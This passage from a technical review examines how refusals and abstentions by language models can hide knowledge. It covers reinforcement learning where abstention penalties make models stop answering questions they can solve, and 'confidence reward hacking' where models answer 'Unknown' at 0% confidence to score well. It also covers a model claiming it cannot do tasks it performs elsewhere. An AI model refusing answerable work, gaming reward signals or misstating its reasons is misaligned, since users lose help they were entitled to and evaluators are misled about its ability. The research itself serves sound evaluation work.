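Safe completions create a different problem for anyone measuring ability. A general overview looks like an attempt to answer, which a bare refusal does not, so a grader could easily take the missing detail for missing knowledge. GPT-5's reply to the pyrotechnics question gave no figures and referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, as a model that didn't know the figures might also have done.

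*ALTSTEER* (2026) continues in this direction. It keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the wording towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

Many current models already offer some safer form of help when they refuse. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found that 39% of the refusals included such help. Bare refusals were most common in three older models (GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1).

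### Whether a refusal can cover for inability

Harmlessness training rewards a refusal whether or not the model knows the answer, so a refusal can hide either ignorance or knowledge. An evaluator who assumes that a refusing model knows the answer may overrate it. Rewording the question sometimes shows whether the model knows the answer, and it showed that o3 had the details it had claimed it couldn't help with.

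The reasons models give for refusing are of limited use here. Li and colleagues found that 70% of refusals appealed to ethics, harm or the law, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules and only 1% claimed inability. But all the prompts were harmful, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary questions, and a model's stated reason may not be why it refused.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the difference between the two kinds of refusal. They built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one type of set, one prompt might ask for the phone number of somebody who doesn't exist, which the model should decline for lack of knowledge. Another might ask for the number of a real private individual, which it should decline on safety grounds. Each had a similar counterpart that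 the model should answer. The researchers used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus a version of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal.

Each layer of a model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers. The researchers subtracted the average list for the answerable prompts from the average for the refused ones, which gave one direction for knowledge refusals and another for safety refusals. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the layer where the directions were closest, the similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. The two kinds of refusal evidently have much in common but are not identical.

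The overlap was also lopsided. A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from these numbers was right about 80% to 86% of the time on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The component specific to knowledge refusals became prominent only in the final layers. There, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separated words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

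Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. Their experiments partly support this. Adding either refusal direction to a model's internal numbers generally made it refuse more prompts it would otherwise have answered. In one example, adding only the part specific to one kind of refusal changed the reason the model gave. However, the lopsided overlap was already present in the early layers, so the grounds for refusing may be partly set early.

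If the two kinds of refusal share mechanisms, safety training might also make a model say "I don't know" more often. The researchers raise the possibility that general refusal training affects both kinds, but they did not test it directly. They did find that models trained on safety refusals before knowledge refusals lost much of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. Reversing the order largely avoided this.

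The study does not show any model hiding knowledge, because its knowledge refusals concerned things that were made up or otherwise unsupported. The researchers also kept only sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended, which excludes the doubtful cases that trouble evaluators most.

### The "learned incapacity" case

Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, describes a model that appears to withhold an ability. Lee suggests that training with human feedback leads a model to claim it can't do things in sensitive areas when it does similar things elsewhere. Lee calls this pattern learned incapacity, by analogy with learned helplessness, in which animals or people stop trying after repeated experiences they cannot control.

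The evidence is one 86-turn conversation in Korean between Lee and an unnamed commercial model. The model analysed the Korean market for AI hiring start-ups in some depth and evaluated other companies freely. When Lee asked it to judge its own provider, it replied that it couldn't see internal documents and was restricted from judging whether the company's conduct was legal. Lee pointed out the discrepancy, and the model agreed that it was obvious to an outside observer.

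Lee's findings are worth investigating further, but they don't establish that training caused the refusals. Lee chose material in which the pattern had appeared, pressed the model repeatedly about its contradictions, and was the only person to categorise the replies. The tasks were also poorly matched, since judging whether a company broke the law may require internal documents, while assessing a market does not. The model's agreement is weak evidence, because models often agree with a user who keeps insisting. Lee also didn't compare the model with the same model before its training on human feedback.

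The paper includes a formula in which the tendency to refuse rises with A − C, where A is the pressure from the model's training and C is its competence. Lee measured neither and uses them only to describe the conversation. Even if they were measurable, an evaluator could not use the formula to distinguish high pressure from low competence, because both would predict the same refusals. Lee says the paper supports no causal or general conclusion. A stronger test would repeatedly ask each company's model the same questions about several AI companies and check whether each model was reluctant to answer only those about its own maker.

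### When a model should decline what it can do

Refusal is still appropriate for some requests. The exam scoring described earlier deducts points only for wrong answers, so a model should answer when it is likely to be right. But when a user asks for a working bomb design, a correct answer is the harmful one, so a high chance of being right is a reason to decline. Anthropic's and OpenAI's methods both keep refusals for such cases. Under OpenAI's policy, a model should politely refuse a user who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the information requested is general enough to be allowed otherwise.

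Brief refusals also have some merit. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that evasiveness could be a virtue in some contexts, and explaining a refusal can itself do harm. In Li and colleagues' study, about 40% of refusals to prompts on suicide and self-harm expressed disapproval of the request, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude.

A proper refusal becomes misleading if the model claims to be unable to do something it is only unwilling to do, or if an evaluator counts the refusal as a lack of ability. Developers can avoid the second problem by measuring ability on a version of the model trained only to be helpful, like the one Anthropic's researchers started with in 2022.

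## Reinforcement learning that pays for "I don't know"

In Anthropic's 2022 training, evasive replies earned high scores by accident. Other researchers reward non-answers on purpose, to stop models from inventing facts. When a program can check the answers, reinforcement learning normally uses the same right-or-wrong scoring as most benchmarks. A three-way reward instead uses the exam scoring described earlier, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, a model scored this way should answer only when its probability of being right is above L/(1 + L). Some models trained with this reward roughly follow the rule, while others decline almost every question, including ones they can easily answer.

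### Stating the penalty without training on it

Telling an existing model about the penalty would be easier than retraining it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tried this with eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA. In each prompt, they offered "I don't know" as an option, gave the points for each outcome and asked the model to maximize its expected score. The penalty for a wrong answer was 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and a control prompt included no penalty.

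At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. A model that answers every question and gets 95% right averages 0.95 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05 points per question, so it would score higher if it abstained every time. Yet the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions. On MedQA, no model abstained at any penalty, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. The exceptions were on GPQA, the hardest of the three sets, where GPT-4o abstained on 5% of questions without a penalty and 21% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3 went from 2% to 11%.

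Some models wrote that answering was risky but answered anyway. At a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 received a problem that asked for the total of two salaries but didn't make clear how much one had risen. It wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong figure.

These models are now old, but the later ones in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 test also scored below zero at the higher stated penalties.

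### Training with the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues then added the penalty to training. They used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and logic puzzles about an island where some people always tell the truth and the rest always lie. They trained six copies, with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The copy with no penalty answered nearly everything and got about 15% wrong. Penalties of 1 to 5 cut errors to around 2%, and those copies declined far more of the hard puzzles than of the easy ones. The copy with a penalty of 20 ended up declining every puzzle.

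They also trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on hard competition mathematics. The last column of the table gives the unpenalized copy's accuracy on the problems that each penalized copy usually declined.

| Penalty | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answering threshold | Unpenalized copy's accuracy on the declined problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 0% | – |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 50% | 34% |
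| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 67% | 41% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 83% | 55% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 91% | 75% |

At a penalty of 1, the model nearly halved its errors and lost less than one percentage point of right answers. In every row, accuracy on the declined problems is below the threshold, so abstaining was the better policy on average. The abstentions could still mislead an evaluator, because at a penalty of 10 the model got 63% of the problems right, while a copy with the same starting point and no penalty got 88%.

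The averages also obscure some over-abstention. The unpenalized copy solved one of the logic puzzles on every attempt, but the copy trained with a penalty of 10 declined to answer it 72% of the time and never answered it incorrectly. In one attempt, the penalized copy followed the same reasoning as the unpenalized copy but abstained one step before the solution.

The researchers gave the copy with a penalty of 1 each puzzle up to 64 times, stopping once it answered. Its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, so about four in five of the extra answers were right. This model often said "I don't know" to puzzles it could solve, because one line of reasoning had failed.

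Another test separates the effect of training from the effect of the prompt. Before any penalty training, Qwen3-1.7B abstained on 6.6% of a set of medical questions when the prompt stated a penalty of 1, and on 5.9% when it stated a penalty of 5. After training at those penalties, it abstained on 46% and 93%, respectively.

A single model that adapts to whatever penalty the question states would be more convenient, and Kalai and colleagues' proposal for benchmarks requires models to adapt this way. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model by varying the penalty from problem to problem and stating it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate on the mathematics problems varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained copies. It behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty.

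### The excuses changed with the penalty

The researchers read 44 of the logic-puzzle abstentions to find the reasons given. In 59%, the stated reason was time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long." In 23%, it was that the puzzle was too hard. Another 14% came after the model's reasoning had reached a contradiction, and 5% cited the number of cases to check.

The reasons the models gave for abstaining depended partly on the penalty. With penalties of 1 and 2, they mostly implied that they could have solved the puzzle with more time. With a penalty of 10, they more often wrote that it was too difficult for them. The reasons were similar whether abstaining avoided an error or meant skipping a puzzle that copies with lower penalties usually solved. Forty-four replies are a small sample, but they give an evaluator little reason to trust a model's explanation of why it didn't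 answer. The unpenalized copy also sometimes wrote that it was stuck and then answered anyway.

### How hard questions can silence easy ones

When the penalty is as severe as 20, a model that declines everything may just be responding sensibly. But *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how training can make a model abstain even on questions where answering would earn more reward.

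Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points and the training questions are half easy and half hard. The model gets 95% of the easy ones right and 10% of the hard ones. Answering an easy question earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80 points on average, and answering a hard one earns 0.10 − 0.90 × 3 = −2.60. The best policy is to answer the easy questions and skip the hard ones, for an average of 0.40. But a model that has not yet learned to tell them apart loses an average of 0.90 points per question if it answers everything. If the same weights control its willingness to answer both kinds, the hard questions will lower that willingness faster than the easy ones raise it.

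Developers usually guard against such drift by subtracting a penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning. This penalty, called the KL term, grows as the model's replies become less like those of the original model. Since the original model answered nearly everything, the penalty should push the new model back towards answering.

Che and colleagues prove that this pull weakens just when it is needed. For a single question, let P be the probability that the model answers and G the expected score from answering. Let v be the log-odds of answering, ln(P/(1 − P)), let v₀ be the same quantity for the original model, and let β be the strength of the anchor. Training then pushes v by an amount proportional to

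P(1 − P) × [G − β(v − v₀)].

Inside the brackets, G is the push from the reward and β(v − v₀) is the pull of the anchor. The factor in front multiplies both, so both weaken together once the model mostly abstains. The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.008 when it answers 0.8% of the time, and 0.00002 when it answers 0.002% of the time.

The reward signal fades because a model that always abstains scores 0 every time and never samples an answer that would have scored more. The KL term's pull toward the reference model fades because the term is computed on the current model's replies. When nearly all of these are "I don't know", a slightly higher or lower chance of answering hardly changes the penalty.

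The anchor's full penalty is also small. If the original model answered 88% of the time, never answering adds about 2.1 to the KL term. With a typical β of 0.01, that is a penalty of 0.02 points per question, whereas answering everything in the example above loses 0.90. Measuring the difference on the original model's replies would keep the pull strong, but standard training measures it on the trained model's replies. In Mohamadi and colleagues' logic-puzzle runs, the anchor was switched off, so nothing pulled the silent copy back toward the original model.

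The collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, the questions share a limited internal signal that governs whether to answer, and training rewards abstaining. If each question had its own signal, the model would end up close to Chow's rule.

A developer could easily miss the problem because the average reward rises throughout. In the example it climbs from −0.90 towards 0, which looks like progress unless the developer also plots how many questions the model answers.

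### Silence on questions the model could answer

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. They mixed questions the model usually got right with ones it usually got wrong, so that answering everything would lose points. The model had to begin each reply with a symbol for either answering or refusing, so the researchers could read its exact probability of answering. They tracked this probability on 500 questions the model was good at but had not been trained on.

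Before training, the median probability that the model would answer these questions was 1.000. In all three runs, it fell to 0.008 or less within ten training steps and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time, as it had been before the drop, so training had stopped it from answering without removing its knowledge. Each forced-answer test used 256 attempts per question, and the researchers could be confident that accuracy was above the answering threshold on at least 432 of the 500 questions.

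A control run used the same questions, anchor and random choices, but the rewards on the hard questions no longer affected the model. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three repetitions, so it was the penalties for errors on hard questions that had made the model stop answering easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the push from the reward was exactly zero on a fixed set of test questions, and the pull of the anchor was practically zero, as the theory predicts.

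Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, collapsed and later recovered. It was more cautious to begin with, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when offered the option of refusing, compared with 91% without the option. Penalty training reduced its median probability of answering to about 0.0001 within ten steps, and it stayed there for roughly 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, the model started answering again. The median returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so the model still left many questions unanswered. Its control run was answering nearly everything after about ten steps.

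The theory allows for this escape, because the easy questions keep pushing the model to answer, even if only weakly. But a developer who stopped at step 5,000 would have had a model that seemed to know almost nothing. Che and colleagues ran this experiment only once at 7 billion parameters, so it is hard to say how often larger models recover or how long they take.

The training algorithm can also change the effective size of the penalty. A popular method called GRPO samples a group of replies to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average. In its standard form, it also divides each reply's difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose seven of eight replies are "I don't know", which scores 0, and the eighth is wrong. The wrong reply gets an adjusted score of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the spread grows in proportion to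 the penalty. When answers are rare, every penalty therefore works like a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering becomes 50%. A developer who chose a penalty of 9 to require 90% confidence would be training the model to answer questions that it gets right only 60% of the time.

### Moving the decision out of training

Che and colleagues address this by no longer rewarding abstention during training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and it is rewarded for both correct answers and accurate confidence. After training, the system withholds any answer whose confidence is below the threshold. Because the model never stops answering during training, it always has something to learn from.

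With the same mix of questions, this method raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model finished with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. An evaluator could also switch off the threshold and see every answer such a system would have withheld.

The confidence in these runs came from a simple readout of the model's internal state. The researchers did not test confidence stated in words, which is what most users and evaluators would see. On their mathematics problems, Mohamadi and colleagues did compare stated confidence with direct training on the three-way reward. When wrong answers carried no penalty, the two methods did about equally well. At a penalty of 10, the model declined 55% of the problems under the confidence method and 34% under direct training, and error rates were similar. Taking abstention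 out of training therefore removes one cause of unnecessary refusals to answer, but badly estimated confidence can still cause them.

### Predicting which runs will collapse

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives a simple way to predict whether a model will stop trying. It considers tasks in which the grader can check one kind of reply but not the other. Suppose a model has to say whether a program has a bug. If it says "buggy", it can give an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm this, but no test can prove the answer "correct" right.

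Let b be the pay for the unchecked verdict, r the pay for an attempt that passes the check, and p the share of attempts that pass. Attempts should survive training if

p × r > b.

The reasoning uses GRPO's comparison of rewards within a group, this time without dividing by their spread. If the unchecked verdict always gets a reward of b and an attempt gets p × r on average, then in any group that contains both, GRPO will reinforce the one with the higher average reward.

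In the three-way reward, the unchecked verdict is "I don't know", because the grader cannot tell whether the model really doesn't know. Adding L to every reward leaves the comparisons unchanged and makes the rewards L for abstaining, 1 + L for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training should therefore preserve answers if p(1 + L) > L, where p is the model's average accuracy over all the training questions. This is Chow's rule again, but applied to average accuracy, whereas a model that followed the rule properly would apply it to each question separately.

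Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K. Before training, the model was right 70% of the time when it answered, so the critical penalty is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. The pay ratio in the table is p(1 + L)/L, and values below 1 predict collapse.

| Penalty | Pay ratio | Answering threshold | Share of problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
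| 1.9 | 1.07 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 0.94 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 0.78 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

The model mostly learned whether to answer at all, not which problems to answer, and its behavior changed abruptly as the penalty rose. At the two lowest penalties, it still answered most of the problems it should have skipped. At the highest, it declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

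The run with a penalty of 2.9 looks like an exception, since its ratio was just below 1 but the model kept answering. It did so because it was also getting better at mathematics. The accuracy of its answers passed the required 75% within 40 steps, while it was still answering often. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between improving and giving up. In the two runs with a penalty of 9.4, accuracy reached 77% and 80%, well short of the required 90%, before the model stopped answering. A similar race may explain one of Mohamadi and colleagues' results. With a penalty of 10, their model at one point declined 97% of the easy logic puzzles but later went back to answering about 90% of them.

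For a stricter test, the researchers used Datalog, a simple logic language. The model had to classify a conclusion as derivable or underivable from some facts and rules. "Derivable" earned a reward even without a valid proof, but "underivable" earned one only if the model correctly listed everything that does follow. In a control condition, "underivable" was rewarded at random, as often as the original model's lists had been valid, so improving its lists did not increase the model's reward. At a reward ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the real check recovered from an early decline, and all four runs with random rewards collapsed.

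This also suggests that rewarding attempts generously at first, then making the reward stricter once the model has improved, might prevent collapse. On a harder version of the Datalog task, models trained this way gave the honest verdict on at least 67% of the underivable problems throughout the second phase. Models trained with the strict reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%. For abstention, the equivalent would be starting with a low penalty and raising it later, which Bottman and Oblomkov did not test.

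They also examined the internal numbers of ten collapsed models that had come to answer "derivable" almost regardless of the truth. Before the reinforcement learning, they had fitted a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from those numbers whether the conclusion follows. In the collapsed models, the same probe scored a random derivable problem higher than a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time, so the models still represented the difference even though their answers no longer reflected it.

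The probe would not have worked with its original cutoff, though. The scores for underivable problems had all moved towards "derivable", and the probe misjudged 55% to 98% of these problems. An evaluator would need some problems with known answers to reset the cutoff. These models were also bluffing rather than abstaining. Che and colleagues' forced answers are more direct evidence that models that abstain still have the knowledge.

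### Why other runs succeeded

Several teams have used three-way rewards without this kind of collapse. The best-known method is TruthRL (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which uses a fixed reward equivalent to a penalty of about 1. Che and colleagues acknowledge that TruthRL and a similar method, TIAR, reduced hallucinations without runaway refusal, and give two reasons why this does not contradict their theory. First, GRPO's rescaling turns every penalty into 1, so it does no harm when the penalty is already 1. Second, a collapse can happen only if answering every question loses points. At a penalty of 1, the model would have to get more than half of its training questions wrong, which is unlikely when developers select the questions carefully or supply documents to help with the answers.

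This explanation is plausible, but Che and colleagues did not measure how often the TruthRL or TIAR models were right on their training questions. They add that a rising average reward would not count against their theory, since the reward also rises during a collapse. They are right, so only coverage or a forced-answer test can show whether the explanation holds for a particular model.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained a weaker and a stronger model on the same medical questions, which allows a useful comparison. They fixed the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the reward for "I don't know". The ratios below come from applying Bottman and Oblomkov's rule to each model's accuracy before training, counting only the questions it chose to answer.

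| Model | Reward for "I don't know" | Pay ratio | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B | −0.5 | 1.92 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Granite 2B | −0.25 | 1.28 | 46% | 46% | 7% |
| Granite 2B | 0 | 0.96 | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| Granite 2B | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 4B | −0.5 | 2.82 | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| Qwen 4B | −0.25 | 1.88 | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen 4B | 0 | 1.41 | 56% | 27% | 16% |
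| Qwen 4B | 0.3 | 1.09 | 48% | 10% | 41% |

The rule fits well. In both runs with a ratio below 1, the model ended up abstaining on most or all questions, and in all six runs above 1 it kept answering most of them. The fit may be partly luck, since Jha and colleagues used only about 100 test questions, and dividing by the spread of the scores, as standard GRPO does, can change the critical ratio.

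The paper presents the work as a success, and for Qwen it partly was. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Qwen's errors fell to 10.3%, from 32.5% when it had to answer everything. Its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%, so it would have been right on roughly half of the questions it declined. Answering earns more than abstaining on average only when the chance of being right is above 65%, so declining those questions was a good trade under this reward.

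Even Granite's abstention is defensible when abstaining earns a reward of 0. Before training, it got about 45% of the questions right when it was free to abstain, so it would probably have been right on about 40% of those it later declined. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A pay ratio below 1 predicts abstention but does not show that it is unjustified.

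The same team had the opposite problem on mathematics. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" to only 0.03% of the problems, so the algorithm had almost no abstentions to reward, and after training the model never abstained. The researchers then trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After further reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the problems, but it got only 35% right, down from 46%.

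Abstain-R1 (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) rewards the model for abstaining when the question can't be answered from the information given, but also requires it to say what is missing, which a grader can check. The plain three-way reward always gives the same reward for a bare "I don't know", whether or not the model could have answered.

Other developers have had the same trouble as Che and colleagues. Bottman and Oblomkov report that the team behind KARL, a 2026 training method, found that a fixed three-way reward made early over-abstention persist. The team responded by letting the model explore before teaching it when to abstain.

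Models do not always collapse when the conditions for it are met, either. In Mohamadi and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the penalty of 10 meant that answering everything would gain points only above 91% accuracy. The unpenalized copy reached only 88%, so answering everything would have lost points, yet the penalized copy still answered about two thirds of the problems. This may be because it reasoned at length before deciding whether to answer, whereas Che and colleagues' models had to decide with their first symbol. Che and colleagues have not tested refusals that can come anywhere in a reply, which is how ordinary chatbots decline.

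Che and colleagues also designed their mix of questions to trigger the collapse, so their results show that it can happen but not how often it does in commercial training. Their questions were short and had answers that a program could grade. All the models trained in these four studies had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and many of the results come from a single run. The largest models may be better at telling easy questions from hard ones early in training, which would make a collapse less likely, but none of the studies tested that.

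## Confidence scores that reward giving up on hard questions

In weather forecasting, hedging has the narrower meaning of publishing a probability that differs from the one the forecaster believes, a definition that Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) credit to Murphy and Epstein (1967). Forecasters have an incentive to hedge when it improves their expected score. The published probability can be higher than the believed one. Under the absolute-difference penalty described earlier, for example, a forecaster who believes 70% gets a better expected score by stating 100%.

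Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A weather forecaster can't influence the weather, but a language model that answers a question and then states its confidence also chooses the answer it is judging. It can reply "Unknown", which a grader will mark wrong, and report 0% confidence, getting a perfect score for its prediction without answering the question.

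This loophole matters for the fix that Che and colleagues proposed, in which a model answers every question and is rewarded for both correct answers and accurate confidence. Whether the model keeps trying depends on the relative weight of the two rewards.

### How much weight confidence can carry

Suppose a model has a chance c of being right and honestly reports it. Its average Brier penalty is c(1 − c), or 0.21 when c is 0.3. Answering "Unknown" at 0% confidence has a penalty of 0. If the Brier score is the whole reward, the model does best by giving up on every question it isn't certain about.

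Adding 1 point for each right answer removes this incentive, as Damani, Puri and colleagues proved in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their proof depends on the relative size of the two parts. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, multiplied the Brier penalty by a weight k, so that the rewards are

right answer: 1 − k(1 − c)²

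wrong answer: −kc²

An honest answer then earns c − kc(1 − c) on average. With k = 1, this simplifies to c². Tan and colleagues call this version Brier-1, and it is the same as Damani and colleagues' reward. With k = 2, or Brier-2, the average is c(2c − 1).

On the 30% question, an honest model under Brier-2 scores 1 − 2 × 0.7² = 0.02 when it is right and −2 × 0.3² = −0.18 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.12. Answering "Unknown" at zero confidence scores 0, so giving up is better. Under Brier-1, the honest answer averages 0.09 and giving up still scores 0.

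| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Brier-1 | Brier-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| "Unknown" at 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under Brier-2, answering scores better than giving up only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. For any weight k above 1, the threshold is (k − 1)/k, which is Chow's rule for an exam with a penalty of k − 1. Brier-2 therefore works like an exam that deducts 1 point for an error without announcing the penalty. Tan and colleagues call the resulting behaviour confidence reward hacking. The name is fair if the developer added the Brier term only to get honest confidence figures, but another developer might want this threshold.

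The resulting records are harder to interpret than those from an exam because "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer with accurate confidence, rather than as an abstention. A confidence of 0% is correct for the reply "Unknown", but it hides the guess the model would have made, which might have had a 30% chance of being right.

### Three conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues set three conditions for a reward that a model can't game in this way. They call them interpretability, proper scoring and best effort:

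- As stated confidence rises, the reward for a right answer must rise and the reward for a wrong answer must fall.
- Whatever the model's chance of being right, it must earn the most on average by stating that chance.
- When the model states its chances honestly, a better chance of being right must bring a higher average reward.

The paper also shows that interpretability follows from proper scoring, so a developer needs to check only proper scoring and best effort. Brier-2 satisfies proper scoring but fails best effort, because an answer with a 10% chance of being right, honestly reported, earns −0.08 on average, while an answer with no chance earns 0.

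There is a quick way to check best effort. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The honest average is cf(c) + (1 − c)g(c), and its slope is

f(c) − g(c) + [cf′(c) + (1 − c)g′(c)].

Under a proper rule the bracket is zero, because an honest model can't gain by slightly shifting its stated confidence. The average therefore rises wherever a right answer scores more than a wrong one at the same confidence. This gap is narrowest at the lowest confidence, so only that point needs checking. At 0%, Brier-1 gives 0 for both right and wrong answers, which just passes. Brier-2 fails because it gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model that has already reported 0% confidence scores higher if it is wrong.

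The logarithmic score, another proper rule, fails this check badly. It penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, with no upper limit. At a confidence of 0.5%, with 1 point added for being right, a right answer earns about −4.3 and a wrong one about −0.005. Damani and colleagues' proof shows that a bounded rule is safe only if the reward for being right is large enough to outweigh the penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits the Brier score's safety to its being bounded, but Brier-2 is also bounded and still fails the check.

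Tan and colleagues also connect safe rewards to the exam scoring of Kalai and colleagues, using a series of exams that all ask the same question. Each exam has a different answering threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model that states 60% confidence answers every exam with a threshold below 60% and leaves the others blank. Brier-1 is the average score over these exams, each weighted by 2(1 − t), so exams with thresholds above 50% make up only a quarter of the total weight. An honest model answers only the exams in which it expects to gain, so its expected average is never below the 0 it would get for leaving them all blank.

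### Training with safe and unsafe rewards

Damani and colleagues tested the safe reward on Qwen2.5-7B. One of their training sets came from HotpotQA, where each question requires combining facts from two of the supplied documents. The trained model got 62.1% of HotpotQA questions right, compared with 63.0% for a model rewarded only for correctness. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model. On mathematics, accuracy was again almost the same (72.7% and 72.9%), and calibration error was 0.10 compared with 0.26. They warned that rewarding calibration alone might teach larger models to give deliberately wrong answers at zero confidence, but they did not show this on practical datasets.

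Tan and colleagues did show this, most clearly on a dataset they call HotpotQA-Modified. Each question starts with ten documents, two of them relevant, and the researchers remove two. Easy questions keep both relevant documents and medium ones keep one. Hard questions keep neither, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The researchers prompt the model to use its existing knowledge as well as the documents, and the grader marks any abstention wrong.

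They trained separate copies of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, with different rewards. In the table, Log-1 is the reward that combines 1 point for a right answer with the logarithmic score.

| Reward | Right, easy | Right, medium | Right, hard | Right, all | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.2% | 27.3% | 12.2% | 27.9% | 0.53 |
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 42.0% | 0.55 |
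| Brier-1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 41.7% | 0.06 |
| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 28.6% | 0.04 |
| Log-1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 0.02 |
| Brier or logarithmic score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.005 |

With Brier-2, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. With either scoring rule alone, it lost almost all of them, as the theory predicts.

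Tan and colleagues print eight replies to each of three questions, chosen as illustrations, from the last step of the Brier-2 run. The model answered the first question with the same production company every time, with a confidence of 60 or 70. It answered the second with "Unknown", "Not provided" or something similar all eight times, always with a confidence of 0. It was inconsistent on the third, giving up six times and answering "Hog" twice, with confidences of 60 and 70.

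### The calibration scores improved

The table's last column could easily mislead an evaluator, because the model's calibration looked better the less it answered. The copy trained on Brier-2 had a smaller calibration error than the one trained on Brier-1, and a Brier score of 0.12 compared with 0.20 (lower is better). It also looked better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong reply, the right one had the higher confidence about 89% of the time, compared with 75% for Brier-1. This is easy to achieve when many of the wrong replies are "Unknown".

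Accuracy might not reveal the problem either. The Brier-2 copy was right about as often as the model before reinforcement learning, so a developer could conclude that training had fixed the confidence scores without affecting ability. The results for Qwen 3 4B, a newer model, would be even more misleading. Its accuracy rose from 31% to 37% during Brier-2 training, which would look like a success to a developer who didn't know that the Brier-1 copy reached 42%. Tan and colleagues warn that a developer may miss the fault if overall accuracy rises.

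Accuracy minus the Brier score is a better summary because it penalizes both giving up and misplaced confidence. On this measure, the Qwen 2.5 copy trained on Brier-1 scored 0.21 and the Brier-2 copy scored 0.17. But the model scored −0.23 before training, so a developer who had only the Brier-2 copy would still see a large improvement.

### Abstention in the other models

Tan and colleagues had other language models judge whether each reply from Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, was an abstention. These are the results on HotpotQA-Modified with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as the judge.

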